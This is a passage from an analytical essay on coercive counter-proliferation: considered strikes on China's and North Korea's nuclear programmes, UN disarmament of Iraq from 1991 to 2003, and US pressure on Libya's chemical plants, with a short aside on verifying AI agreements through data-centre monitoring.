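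## Strikes considered but not carried out against China and North Korea

The United States and the Soviet Union both considered attacking a rival's nuclear plants before India did. American officials spent much of 1963 and 1964 looking for a way to stop China's first bomb. In 1969 Soviet officials hinted that they might destroy China's nuclear plants, and in 1994 the Pentagon prepared a strike on North Korea. None of these attacks took place. In 1969 and 1994, unlike in the Israeli raids, the target knew of the danger and had something it could concede.

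### American plans against China, 1963–64

Mao Zedong ordered a full nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy expected a Chinese nuclear test to be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". Burr and Richelson (2000), in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, quote an arms control official who heard Kennedy wonder aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could take out the Chinese facilities. McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, later dismissed such conversations as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but the declassified files record a good deal of planning.

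In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, listed ways to get China to accept a ban on nuclear tests. They included trade and food aid, sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea, air raids and a tactical nuclear weapon. General Curtis LeMay, the acting chairman, called open military force "unrealistic". China might retaliate, and a government forced to sign a treaty could break it later (the commitment problem). The chiefs thought whether China escalated or gave in might depend on Soviet cooperation.

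Moscow had once helped China's programme but had since fallen out with Beijing. In January Averell Harriman, a veteran diplomat, had told Kennedy that the United States and the Soviet Union together could compel China to stop, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary". When Bundy raised the subject in May, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, complained instead about an American plan for a NATO nuclear force that would give West Germany a role. A Pentagon official then drafted a series of joint steps, from persuasion to American and Soviet air strikes, and argued that Washington would have to drop or change the NATO plan to get Soviet agreement. Kennedy was willing to consider that, but Secretary of State Dean Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved in the plan.

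The idea of a disguised attack also came up. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, mentioned an "accidental drop" on Chinese facilities in his diary entry about a White House meeting on 21 June. The National Security Archive's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) reproduces the passage, which the State Department's official history leaves out.

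In July, while Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate the Limited Test Ban Treaty, Kennedy cabled asking him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would take action against China's programme or accept American action. Historians still disagree about whether "action" meant bombing. Khrushchev wanted neither. He said that a nuclear-armed China would become "more restrained", because those without such weapons shouted the loudest. He also had political reasons to refuse. A Chinese delegation had just broken off bitter ideological talks in Moscow, and Burr and Richelson think any leak about plotting with Washington would have damaged him among other communists.

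The Americans then considered acting without him. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed that Taiwanese commandos raid the plants with American transport. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could fly that far without being shot down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba that he had approved in 1961. In December the Joint Chiefs reported that a conventional air attack was feasible but recommended considering nuclear weapons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*.

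Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the most careful case against a strike. In *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action Against the Chinese Communist Nuclear Facilities*, Johnson (1964) estimated that an attack would put the plants out of operation for four or five years at best. Unless the United States could use that time to change something basic in Asia, it would then have to decide whether to attack again in worse conditions. Lasting damage would require destroying laboratories, which aerial photographs could not identify, and probably killing the scientists. China might retaliate against Taiwan. Johnson didn't think the danger justified these risks, because a China with a few bombs would still be far weaker than the United States and would probably act cautiously.

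Johnson also considered whether the United States should threaten a strike. He advised against a general warning because China would respond by building air defences around the plants and would cite the warning as proof that it needed a bomb. Such a warning might also seem to cover cases where the United States would not want to act, such as an attack on Taiwan's small offshore islands. He was more open to a threat made in response to a specific act of aggression, and thought there was a strong possibility that China would then halt its advance. In September 1964 William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, suggested that Rusk hint at preventive action in a speech. Johnson objected for much the same reasons.

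Johnson warned that American intelligence might have missed some of China's nuclear sites. It had also misjudged the ones it knew about. His study listed a plutonium reactor at Baotou, where there was none, and an unfinished enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which had in fact been producing highly enriched uranium since January. Johnson thought covert action was the most politically feasible option and that a Taiwanese team might manage to destroy Baotou, but that simultaneous raids on several sites would be difficult. A successful raid on Baotou alone would have left Lanzhou, which supplied the uranium for China's first bomb, in operation.

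On 15 September 1964, Rusk, Bundy, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and CIA Director John McCone agreed that they would rather let China test than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", though they would consider attacking the plants if fighting broke out for other reasons. Rusk seems to have given up on prevention by then. McCone's *Memorandum for the Record* (1964) records Rusk saying that even an exact test date would not matter to him, since he knew of no political action he would take. President Lyndon Johnson approved the advisers' recommendations, which included one more approach to Moscow. Ten days later, Dobrynin told Bundy that a Chinese bomb had no importance against either superpower.

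This rebuff ended hopes of joint action, and Burr and Richelson write that it effectively settled the argument. But the president and his advisers had already rejected acting alone. President Johnson was running for election as the peace candidate and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, suggests that Robert Johnson's study may also have influenced the decision.

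China exploded its first device on 16 October. Four days later Seaborg told the cabinet that it had used uranium, to his commission's surprise.

Some officials still thought restraint was a mistake. Henry Rowen of the Pentagon had argued in September for a limited air attack, calling the consequences over 15 years of a Chinese bomb "horrendous". Walt Rostow, the State Department's head of planning, replied that nuclear weapons make states cautious. Burr's *The United States, China, and the Bomb* notes that George Rathjens, an arms control official, argued in December that destroying China's plants would discourage imitators. China did not become the reckless power that Kennedy had feared, which supports Rostow's view. But Rowen had also warned that China might pass nuclear technology to others, and China later helped Pakistan build a bomb.

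### Soviet hints of a strike on China, 1969

Five years later the Soviets sounded out the Americans about the same thing. On 2 March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet patrol on Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, killing some 50 soldiers, according to *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict, 1969* (Burr, 2001). Mao probably meant to deter Moscow, which had invaded Czechoslovakia the year before, but Soviet leaders saw the ambush as aggression. After a second battle on 15 March, they offered border talks while hinting that they might use nuclear weapons, especially against China's nuclear facilities. The Soviets had doubled their conventional forces near the border in three years, according to the *1969 CINCPAC China Assessment* (Nautilus Institute, 2000).

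Beijing dismissed the early hints, and in May it was still demanding that Moscow first admit that the nineteenth-century border treaties were unequal. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a KGB officer working under diplomatic cover, asked William Stearman of the State Department how Washington would react to a Soviet attack on Chinese nuclear facilities. On 27 August Richard Helms, the CIA director, told reporters that Moscow had been asking foreign governments such questions. The Soviet and Chinese premiers, Alexei Kosygin and Zhou Enlai, met at Beijing airport on 11 September, and border talks opened in October.

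Gerson (2010), in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict*, calls this a rare success for nuclear compellence. His main evidence is that China ignored public threats in March but agreed to talks within weeks of learning about the Soviet soundings. He reasons that Beijing took the soundings seriously because a state would not raise such a plan with other governments unless it meant to act. But a bluffing government also has a good reason to raise such a plan if it expects someone to leak the conversation.

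An American cable of 5 August in Burr's collection reports that Zhou had already told a Pakistani visitor he was ready to make some concessions on the border. The cable dates from about two weeks before Davydov's question and three weeks before Helms spoke. But Zhou also told the visitor that he feared a Soviet "preemptive attack". The cable therefore weakens the claim that the August soundings changed China's position, but it is consistent with the view that months of Soviet pressure did.

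China also conceded little beyond agreeing to talk, and the two countries reached no conclusive settlement for more than a decade, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Sino Soviet Border Dispute Fact Sheet* (2023). Moscow was demanding border talks, not nuclear disarmament, and China carried out two nuclear tests in 1969. Even if Gerson is right, the case shows only that a nuclear threat can bring a rival into talks, which is much easier than making it give up a weapons programme.

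It is still unclear whether the Soviets were bluffing. Burr leaves open whether Davydov was trying to frighten China, testing reactions to a real plan, or both. American officials disagreed at the time. In a joint *National Intelligence Estimate* of 1969, the US intelligence agencies saw "some chance" that Moscow might think it could strike without getting into a long war. The State Department thought an attack was less likely than not and called Davydov's question a "curiosity". Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote in the margin of a memo that the "Soviets would not ask such questions lightly".

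Moscow had good reasons to hold back. American analysts doubted that a strike could permanently remove the Chinese military threat, and Zhou had said that China would answer with a war that would "know no boundaries". China had few nuclear weapons and little confidence in them, so it relied on its huge population and its readiness for a long conventional war. These reasons would have applied whether the Soviet leaders were bluffing from the start or dropped a real plan, so the lack of an attack doesn't show which they did.

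Even after agreeing to talks, China's leaders began to suspect that the Soviets would use the negotiations as cover for a surprise nuclear attack. By mid-October Mao and other leaders had left Beijing, and on 18 October China put its nuclear forces on full alert, the only time it has done so. This was an extreme case of Pauly's assurance dilemma. The threat had become so believable that its targets no longer trusted compliance to protect them. A Soviet commander who noticed the alert could easily have mistaken it for preparations for a first strike.

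### North Korea, 1994

North Korea had a small reactor at Yongbyon well suited to making plutonium. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found that their samples did not match North Korea's account of how much plutonium it had made. The agency demanded a special inspection, and in March 1993 North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal three months later, after talks with the United States. Fuhrmann writes that South Korea had considered raiding Yongbyon as early as 1991.

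The crisis became acute in May 1994, when North Korea began unloading the reactor's roughly 8,000 fuel rods. It refused to let inspectors set aside the rods that would have revealed how much plutonium it had already made. The fuel held enough plutonium for about five bombs. Once the rods had cooled, North Korea could separate the plutonium and hide it, which would make a strike much less useful.

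William Perry, the US defense secretary, had the Pentagon prepare a plan to destroy the Yongbyon facilities. He later said he and his colleagues had been "prepared to risk a war to stop it". The planners were confident they could destroy the known buildings. But American intelligence thought North Korea might already have separated enough plutonium for one or two bombs, and did not know where it was.

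Seoul was the greater problem because it lies within range of North Korean artillery. In May American commanders told President Bill Clinton that the first three months of a war could cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties, as well as a great many civilian deaths. A strike on Yongbyon might not have led to war, but Washington could not count on North Korea to refrain from retaliating. South Korea's president, Kim Young-sam, later said he had told Clinton that he would not commit South Korean troops to such a war.

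Fuhrmann argues that Washington refrained from striking China and North Korea partly because of the likely military consequences. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps 2009), which examined attacks and seriously considered attacks between 1941 and 2000, is in some tension with this. It found that the prospect of retaliation does not generally deter states from attacking nuclear programmes, and that the perceived threat from the programme matters more. Both could be true if fear of a rival's bomb leads a government to plan a strike, while the likely military consequences help determine whether it carries out the plan. Data that include both attacks and plans may not separate those decisions well.

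Clinton's advisers preferred to start with United Nations sanctions. North Korea said it would treat sanctions as an act of war, so the Pentagon wanted to send reinforcements first. But the reinforcements might also provoke an attack, because the United States had spent months building up its forces before it attacked Iraq in 1991, and North Korea might strike before a similar build-up was complete. This is close to the problem of Fearon's gunslingers, except that here the defensive preparations could have triggered the fighting.

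On 16 June Clinton was meeting his advisers to choose among the options for reinforcement when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang, where he had gone as a private citizen with Clinton's consent. Carter reported that North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, would freeze the programme and let the inspectors stay if talks resumed, and then announced this on CNN. The White House added the conditions that North Korea not refuel the reactor or separate plutonium from the rods, and Kim accepted. Kim Il Sung died on 8 July, but his son Kim Jong Il continued the negotiations.

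It is hard to say how much the threat contributed. North Korea had proposed in 1993 to exchange its reactors for light-water reactors, which are harder to use for weapons, so it was interested in a bargain well before Perry's strike plan. Yet it unloaded the fuel even though a bargain was possible, and offered the freeze only when sanctions and more American troops seemed close. Carter let Kim concede to a distinguished visitor rather than to an ultimatum. He also made it awkward for Washington to refuse the offer by going on television.

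The offer probably had the most influence on the content of the deal, while the pressure and the visit probably had the most influence on when it was reached. The effect of the strike plan is especially doubtful, because Washington never presented it as an ultimatum and the measures North Korea could see coming were sanctions and reinforcements. The outcome resembles the late deals in Bas and Coe's model, where the risk of conflict is high and the proliferating state gets generous terms.

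### The Agreed Framework and its collapse

The United States and North Korea signed the Agreed Framework in Geneva on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its reactor, its plutonium separation plant and two larger reactors under construction, and eventually to dismantle them all. It also agreed to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and let the IAEA monitor the freeze. The United States agreed to arrange for two light-water reactors by a target date of 2003, and to supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime. It also promised formal assurances that it would not use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against North Korea, and both sides agreed to move towards normal relations.

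The sequence of steps partly protected each side. North Korea did not have to account fully for its past plutonium until much of the first new reactor was in place, and it would not receive the key nuclear parts until it had done so. It could keep the old plants until the new ones were finished, so it could restart them if the deal failed.

The freeze on plutonium held for eight years, longer than the delay Robert Johnson had expected from bombing China, though the comparison is rough because the countries and programmes were so different. North Korea never finished the two larger reactors, which could have made plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. But the oil often arrived late, the US Congress disliked paying for it, and workers did not pour the first concrete for the light-water reactors until August 2002.

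In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret uranium enrichment programme. They said North Korean officials had admitted it, which North Korea denied. The United States and its partners stopped the oil shipments. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted the reactor and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. It could now separate the plutonium in the rods that had been at the centre of the 1994 crisis. It tested its first nuclear device on 9 October 2006, and in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a working enrichment plant.

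The enrichment programme shows a weakness in both the deal and the strike plan. Inspectors at Yongbyon could confirm that the frozen plants were idle, but could not rule out nuclear work elsewhere. Bombing Yongbyon would not have stopped that work either, and might have given North Korea more reason to pursue it.

North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by September 2017, and that year it tested missiles that could probably reach the American mainland. By 2026 it was an established nuclear power. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in 2025 that North Korea had about 50 warheads and enough fissile material for up to 40 more. A 2022 North Korean law provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the country's command system.

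## Iraq under United Nations disarmament, 1991 to 2003

After an American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in February 1991, UN inspectors went into Iraq with much wider powers than the inspectors at Yongbyon had. For 12 years the United States and its allies backed the inspectors with sanctions, air strikes and finally an invasion force. Iraq destroyed nearly all its banned weapons early in that period but could not prove it, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had.

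### The terms of Resolution 687

On 3 April 1991 the UN Security Council adopted *Resolution 687*, which offered Iraq a formal ceasefire in return for disarmament. Iraq had to accept the internationally supervised destruction of its chemical and biological weapons, its missiles with a range above 150 kilometres, and the plants that made them. It also had to give up all work on nuclear weapons. The IAEA oversaw nuclear disarmament, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), oversaw the rest.

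Iraq had 15 days to declare what it owned and where. The inspectors would check that declaration and could also inspect other sites they chose. In August the Council demanded that Iraq give the inspectors immediate, unrestricted access. The drafters seem to have expected the work to go quickly, since they allowed 45 days to write a plan and 45 more to carry it out.

The threat behind the resolution was a return to war, and the assurance was an end to the sanctions that the Council had imposed when Iraq invaded Kuwait. The assurance was weaker than it looked, because Iraq could disarm completely and still have no right to ordinary trade. Paragraph 22 let Iraq export oil freely once the Council agreed that disarmament was complete, but any of the five permanent members could block that agreement. Another paragraph covered the ban on selling goods to Iraq and made relief depend on the Iraqi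 government's "policies and practices" in general.

### What the inspectors found

When the bombing began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list, but inspectors eventually found more than 20. After the raid on Osirak, Saddam had told his scientists to avoid foreign purchases that might alert intelligence agencies, and they pursued several enrichment methods in secret. The most advanced, which used large electromagnets to separate uranium isotopes, first worked in January 1986. According to Pauly's *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the Iraqi chapter of *The Art of Coercion*, Israeli intelligence heard nothing about the enrichment programme until 1989. Coalition aircraft wrecked the well-known research centre at Tuwaitha, but planners could not deliberately target nuclear plants they had not identified. *Attacking the Atom* finds that wartime raids on nuclear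 programmes often failed for lack of such intelligence.

Saddam at first wanted to continue his weapons programmes. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran the centrifuge research, recalled an order to resume it straight after the war. Resolution 687 and the risk of renewed fighting changed Saddam's mind, and he let the inspectors in. But on the advice of his son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who oversaw the programmes, he chose to declare only what the UN already knew about. Iraq declared part of its chemical weapons and missiles, and none of its nuclear or biological weapons work.

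The inspectors uncovered the rest bit by bit. In June 1991 they photographed trucks carrying enrichment magnets away from a site they had come to inspect, and Iraq admitted to the programme in July. In September Iraqi guards held a team in a car park to stop it leaving with documents about the nuclear weapons effort. When inspectors produced evidence about Al-Atheer, where Iraqis had worked on the bomb itself, Saddam let them demolish its eight buildings rather than explain their purpose. American officials called the pattern "cheat and retreat". By 1998 UNSCOM had supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, some 38,000 chemical munitions and Iraq's main germ-weapons plant, Al Hakam.

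### Air strikes and stand-offs

In January 1993 Iraq refused to let UNSCOM use its own aircraft to fly inspectors in. On 17 January, three days before President George H. W. Bush left office, American ships fired more than 40 cruise missiles at Zaafaraniya, an industrial complex near Baghdad that had made parts for the enrichment magnets. Inspectors had already been through the complex, so the strike was mainly a punishment. One missile hit a Baghdad hotel and killed two people. Within days Iraq allowed the flights. The demand was easy to meet because Saddam could comply without revealing anything, and everyone could see the planes land.

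Saddam gained less from larger concessions. In November 1993, after refusing for two years, Iraq accepted long-term monitoring in the hope of ending the sanctions, but they stayed in place. In October 1994 Saddam moved Republican Guard divisions towards Kuwait, planning to trade their withdrawal for sanctions relief, and backed down when the United States stood firm.

In August 1995 Kamil fled to Jordan and began talking to UN inspectors and American intelligence. Within a week Saddam's officials had listed what Kamil knew, and Iraq then declared all of it, including biological warheads for missiles and the crash nuclear effort of 1990. Guards trucked a hidden archive to Kamil's chicken farm, and officials steered the inspectors there so that he would take the blame. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on the boxes, as though someone had thrown dirt on them to make them look long forgotten.

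The CIA later judged that the handover was a genuine attempt to disclose the truth. At the time, however, the handover convinced UNSCOM that Iraq's top leaders had been deceiving it for four years, and the inspectors began asking to enter military headquarters and Saddam's palaces. Iraqi leaders took those requests as proof that the real aim of the inspections was to overthrow them.

The confrontations of 1997 and 1998 grew out of these searches. From September 1997 Iraq burned documents, barred inspectors from sites, banned Americans from the teams and threatened to shoot down UNSCOM's surveillance aircraft. It gave way in November. In February 1998, as American and British forces gathered in the Gulf, the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, went to Baghdad and agreed on special rules for visits to the palaces. That summer, laboratories reported traces of VX, a nerve agent, on fragments of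 Iraqi warheads, though French and Swiss tests were inconclusive. Inspectors also found an air force record of chemical munitions used in the war with Iran. Iraqi officials took it from them, partly because they feared Iran would use it to claim damages.

Iraq suspended cooperation on 5 August 1998 and stopped all monitoring on 31 October. It agreed to resume cooperation on 14 November to avoid an American air strike. A month later UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq's conduct had made progress impossible. The inspectors withdrew, and on 16 December the United States and Britain began Operation Desert Fox, a four-day bombing campaign.

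The inspectors left Iraq because American and British bombing was about to start, though people often say that Saddam threw them out. He then kept them out for almost four years, so the United States and Britain lost the inspections that the bombing was meant to enforce.

Desert Fox had also weakened the next threat of force. Before the bombing, Saddam told his advisers that air strikes were likely but a full war was not. The Iraq Survey Group, which the Pentagon and the CIA set up after the 2003 invasion to investigate Iraq's weapons, found that he came to see Desert Fox as the worst he could expect from Western military pressure. Charles Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM who oversaw the group's final report, wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Saddam knew blocking inspectors for an hour or two risked only more sanctions and very limited strikes.

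### The return of inspectors in 2002

A threat to Saddam Hussein's rule changed that calculation. In February 2002 President George W. Bush said of him, "Maybe if he thinks we'll overthrow him, he'll change", and his administration began moving an army to the Gulf. On 8 November the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, in which it found Iraq in "material breach" of its obligations and demanded access to every site, including palaces, and private interviews with scientists.

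The British representative called Resolution 1441 Iraq's final opportunity. According to the United Nations record of the meeting, the American representative added that nothing in the text stopped a state from enforcing the Council's resolutions itself. The Arms Control Association's *UN Security Council Resolution 1441* noted that members still disagreed about which violations would justify war.

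Saddam gave way, and inspectors from UNMOVIC, which the Security Council created in 1999 to replace UNSCOM, started work on 27 November 2002. By the time they left on 18 March 2003, they had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which had not been inspected before. Saddam told his officers to cooperate completely. Iraq relented on surveillance flights and private interviews, and in March it began destroying its Al Samoud II missiles, which had flown 183 kilometres in tests.

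The Iraq Survey Group attributes Saddam's decision to admit inspectors to the risk of war, and Pauly concedes that the assurance dilemma doesn't explain it. There is therefore a good case that force obtained access, both here and in the smaller reversals of 1993 and 1998. But Saddam had little left to hide by 2002, so he gave up less by admitting inspectors than a state with a working programme would.

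The threat also had a time limit. Early in 2003 the Pentagon told the White House that its troops could not stay ready for war through the summer heat. A treaty that relies on a mobilised army to secure access for inspectors will face the same difficulty, because a thorough inspection may take longer than the army can stay ready.

### Why Iraq did not prove that it had disarmed

In July 1991, alarmed by how thorough the inspections were, Saddam ordered Kamil to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. The Iraq Survey Group concluded in its key findings that Saddam ended the nuclear programme that year and that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons. Iraq appears to have destroyed its biological weapons by 1992, although it kept expanding the Al Hakam plant for possible future production.

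The group also found that Saddam meant to rebuild his arsenal once sanctions ended. It found no written plan and relied largely on what his aides had heard him say or had inferred. Some of those aides were prisoners worried about prosecution.

The best-known explanation for Saddam's behaviour is that he was bluffing Iran. In June 2004 he told an FBI interviewer that he had kept inspectors out mainly because he feared Iran more than American retaliation. According to notes quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saddam's Weapons Bluff Aimed at Iran*, he thought inspectors would have shown Iran where to do the most damage. He also let his generals believe in a hidden capability until December 2002, and their morale fell when he told them the truth.

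Fear of Iran may well have contributed to Saddam's refusal to readmit inspectors between 1998 and 2002, but it explains the rest of his behaviour poorly. Iraq publicly denied having banned weapons, which would have undercut a bluff meant to deter Iran, and Pauly found no new support for the bluffing theory in the captured Iraqi records. Those records show Saddam worrying about sanctions and American intentions. In 1998 he told his advisers, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

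There is better evidence that Saddam Hussein stopped believing compliance would help. As early as August 1991 he complained that he had given the Americans everything and received "not even a piece of bread". In fact he was still hiding his biological programme, so distrust cannot explain his first lies. He probably told those because he hoped the inspections would be short and easy to satisfy.

But the Americans later confirmed his suspicions. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations, although paragraph 22 promised relief on oil exports in return. In October 1998 Congress made the overthrow of Saddam official American policy. Saddam repeatedly asked his ministers whether they wanted sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. In the earlier threshold calculation, s is 1 for a target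 who expects sanctions either way, and no threat can overcome that.

Washington had reason to be wary of ending the sanctions, because if Saddam intended to rebuild his weapons programmes, that would have given him the money to do it. Pauly places the commitment problem on the American side, but the Iraq Survey Group's evidence suggests that both sides had one. The long-term monitoring that Iraq accepted in 1993 might have eased the problem if inspectors had stayed after the sanctions ended.

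A treaty can specify what relief a state gets for each step it takes, and can keep inspectors in place afterwards, but these terms do little good if the enforcer wants to remove the government. In March 2003 Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq, while saying privately that American forces would go in even if Saddam left.

Poor records would have made disarmament hard to prove even if both sides had been sincere. In 1991 Iraqi officials destroyed many of the documents along with the weapons, to hide that the weapons had ever existed. Amir al-Sa'adi, Saddam's science adviser, thought the secret destruction had harmed Iraq as much as the decision to invade Kuwait. In May 1995 Kamil was still wondering how to account for 17 tons of biological material without admitting how far the programme had gone.

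Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues in *Cheater's Dilemma* that Iraq's leadership had trouble controlling the officials who were supposed to carry out its policy. They kept acting as if they had something to hide even after Saddam ordered full cooperation in August 1995, according to the Belfer Center's summary of a talk she gave. In 1997 one minister made his staff certify, on pain of death, that they held no weapons documents. A year later Saddam set up a committee to purge state companies of records about past programmes. He also had inspectors turned away from a party building in late 1998 because he thought they would reveal his location to American bombers.

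Iraq's secret destruction of weapons in 1991 probably did the most lasting damage, because it left Iraq unable to prove that it had disarmed when it later wanted to. Distrust of the United States is the main reason Saddam gave up trying in 1998. A treaty can avoid the first problem fairly easily by requiring states to destroy weapons in front of inspectors and promising not to punish them for admitting what they once had.

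### Acting on false intelligence

Iraq's conduct made it look guilty. In 2006 the CIA reviewed its mistakes in *Misreading Intentions*, which the National Security Archive later published. According to the passages quoted by Time, Iraq's history of cheating and retreating had made it hard for analysts to take new Iraqi statements at face value. The review also faulted analysts for not considering how events looked to a paranoid dictatorship.

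Iraq's leaders were also confused about what the United States knew. Duelfer writes that Saddam knew he had no weapons and felt that the United States must know it too. Abd al-Tawab Huwaysh, the minister in charge of Iraq's military industries, began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something from him, because he could not see why Bush would make such threats without irrefutable information.

On 7 March 2003 the IAEA's ElBaradei told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The Bush administration did not believe that inspections could settle the matter. Dick Cheney, by then vice-president, had argued that defectors often revealed more than inspectors did, citing Kamil, whose defection had led Iraq to disclose most of what it was still hiding. The invasion began on 20 March, and the Iraq Survey Group later found no stockpiles of banned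 weapons.

The Arms Control Association points out that Resolution 687 had put the burden of proof on Iraq. An empty building could therefore mean that Iraq had disarmed or that it had hidden its weapons well, and a government that already suspected Iraq could take each fruitless inspection as a sign of better hiding. Resolution 1441 didn't settle who would decide whether Iraq had complied, and the United States decided for itself. A treaty enforced by strikes would need to specify who judges whether a state has broken it and what evidence a compliant state could offer to prevent an attack.

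## Chemical weapons plants in Libya, Sudan and Syria

A state accused of making chemical weapons may find it even harder to prove its innocence than Iraq did, because the same factory can often make medicines, pesticides or nerve gas. *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a 1993 study by the Office of Technology Assessment for the US Congress, treats an undeclared nuclear plant in a country that has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty as close to proof of a weapons programme. Civilian chemical plants, according to the study, are hundreds of times more numerous than nuclear ones and use many of the same ingredients and machines as weapons plants. Some could switch to nerve agents within weeks or months. In 1993 no reliable method existed for detecting such production from outside the site, so the study concluded that "intent cannot be inferred directly from capability".

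Data centres present much the same difficulty. They are easier to find than chemical plants, since 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips give off about 10 megawatts of heat, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). But *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) concludes that monitoring from outside is poor at detecting forbidden software. In one respect data centres are harder to judge than chemical plants, because an inspector who finds AI chips cannot tell from them what the site is for. AMC Insights (2026), from Uppsala University, points out that sarin, a nerve agent, has no civilian use, whereas a cluster of AI chips can train medical models.

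### Rabta and Tarhuna

In the 1980s Libya built a large complex at Rabta, in the desert southwest of Tripoli, with help from the West German company Imhausen-Chemie. Libya called it a pharmaceutical plant. The Los Angeles Times' *Verification of Gas Plant a Murky Task* reported that American experts had few doubts it was for chemical weapons. Both may have been partly right. The same newspaper's *Despite Its Peace Overtures, Libya Still Tied to Terrorists* cited a diplomat in Tripoli who said that much of the plant was legitimate but one section was not. Treaties at the time banned only the use of chemical weapons in war, not their production, so there were no inspectors to send.

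The United States first put pressure on Libya's suppliers. When West Germany failed to act against its firms, the United States made the dispute public just before an international conference on chemical weapons in January 1989, as The Trench (2018) recounts. West German and other suppliers withdrew, and American officials thought for a time that work had stopped before full production.

In March 1990 the White House said production had resumed, and its spokesman, Marlin Fitzwater, called for "vigorous action". When reporters asked what that meant, he said "nothing is ruled out", according to the Roanoke Times. The United States had bombed Tripoli four years earlier, so Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, had reason to take the hint seriously.

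On 14 March Libya announced that a fire had destroyed the plant. JTA's *Israel, U.S. Deny Role in Rabta Fire; Unknown Libyan Group Takes Credit* reports that Libya blamed Israel, the United States and West Germany, that all three denied involvement, and that an unknown Libyan opposition group claimed responsibility. But American and French satellite photographs showed very little damage, according to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*. The Libyans had painted burn marks on undamaged buildings, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Libya Has Trouble Building the Most Deadly Weapons*. They had also kept foreign workers out of the plant on the morning before the fire. Diplomats in Tripoli thought Libya had set the fire to ward off an air raid.

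If they were right, the American threat was credible enough to make Gaddafi act, but he thought it better to fake compliance than to comply. He could try this because inspectors had no right to enter the plant. Sources disagree about what happened to production afterwards. American officials said the plant was still operating, whereas the Federation of American Scientists writes that Libya closed it in 1990, after making up to 100 tons of agent, and reopened it in 1995 as a pharmaceutical plant.

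Libya also started building underground. In the Los Angeles Times' *Kadafi Building Chemical Warfare Facility, U.S. Says*, a Pentagon official said this was to protect chemical weapons "from what happened in Iraq". Robert Johnson had expected China to react to a general warning in much the same way.

By 1996 the United States had turned its attention to a plant inside a mountain at Tarhuna, southeast of Tripoli, which Libya described as part of an irrigation project. On 3 April William Perry, the defense secretary, showed his evidence to Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak. Asked about using force, Perry told reporters, "I wouldn't rule anything out and I wouldn't rule anything in" (Lancaster 1996, *Perry Presses U.S. Charge Against Libya*). He soon went further, saying that reporters could consider his statement a warning to Libya if they wished, and the Pentagon published an artist's drawing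 of the plant (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. Hints It Would Bomb Libyan Weapons Facility*). When some people took his words to include nuclear weapons, Perry said he would never recommend using one against such a target (Arms Control Wonk 2007).

Analysts believe that Libya suspended its chemical weapons work at Tarhuna. This demand was easier to meet than the one over Rabta, because Libya only had to leave a plant unfinished and could do so without admitting anything. The threat may well have helped, but Libya never explained its decision and was also having trouble buying equipment abroad.

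### Libya's decision in 2003

On 19 December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. The following month it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the treaty in force since 1997 that bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons. American and British teams removed the nuclear equipment, and Libya later received permission to convert Rabta into a genuine medicine factory.

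Supporters of the Iraq war credited the invasion with Libya's decision to give up its weapons programmes. Libyan envoys had approached British intelligence in March 2003, as the coalition prepared to attack Iraq, and Libya announced the decision six days after American soldiers captured Saddam Hussein. A spokesman for Italy's prime minister, Silvio Berlusconi, said Gaddafi had told Berlusconi that he had seen what happened in Iraq and was afraid. In October 2003 the United States and its partners also stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya, which made the nuclear programme hard to deny.

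Others stress the sanctions. The UN imposed its sanctions in 1992 over the bombing of an American airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland, and suspended them in 1999 when Gaddafi handed over two suspects for trial. American sanctions continued and kept out companies that Libya wanted for its ageing oil industry.

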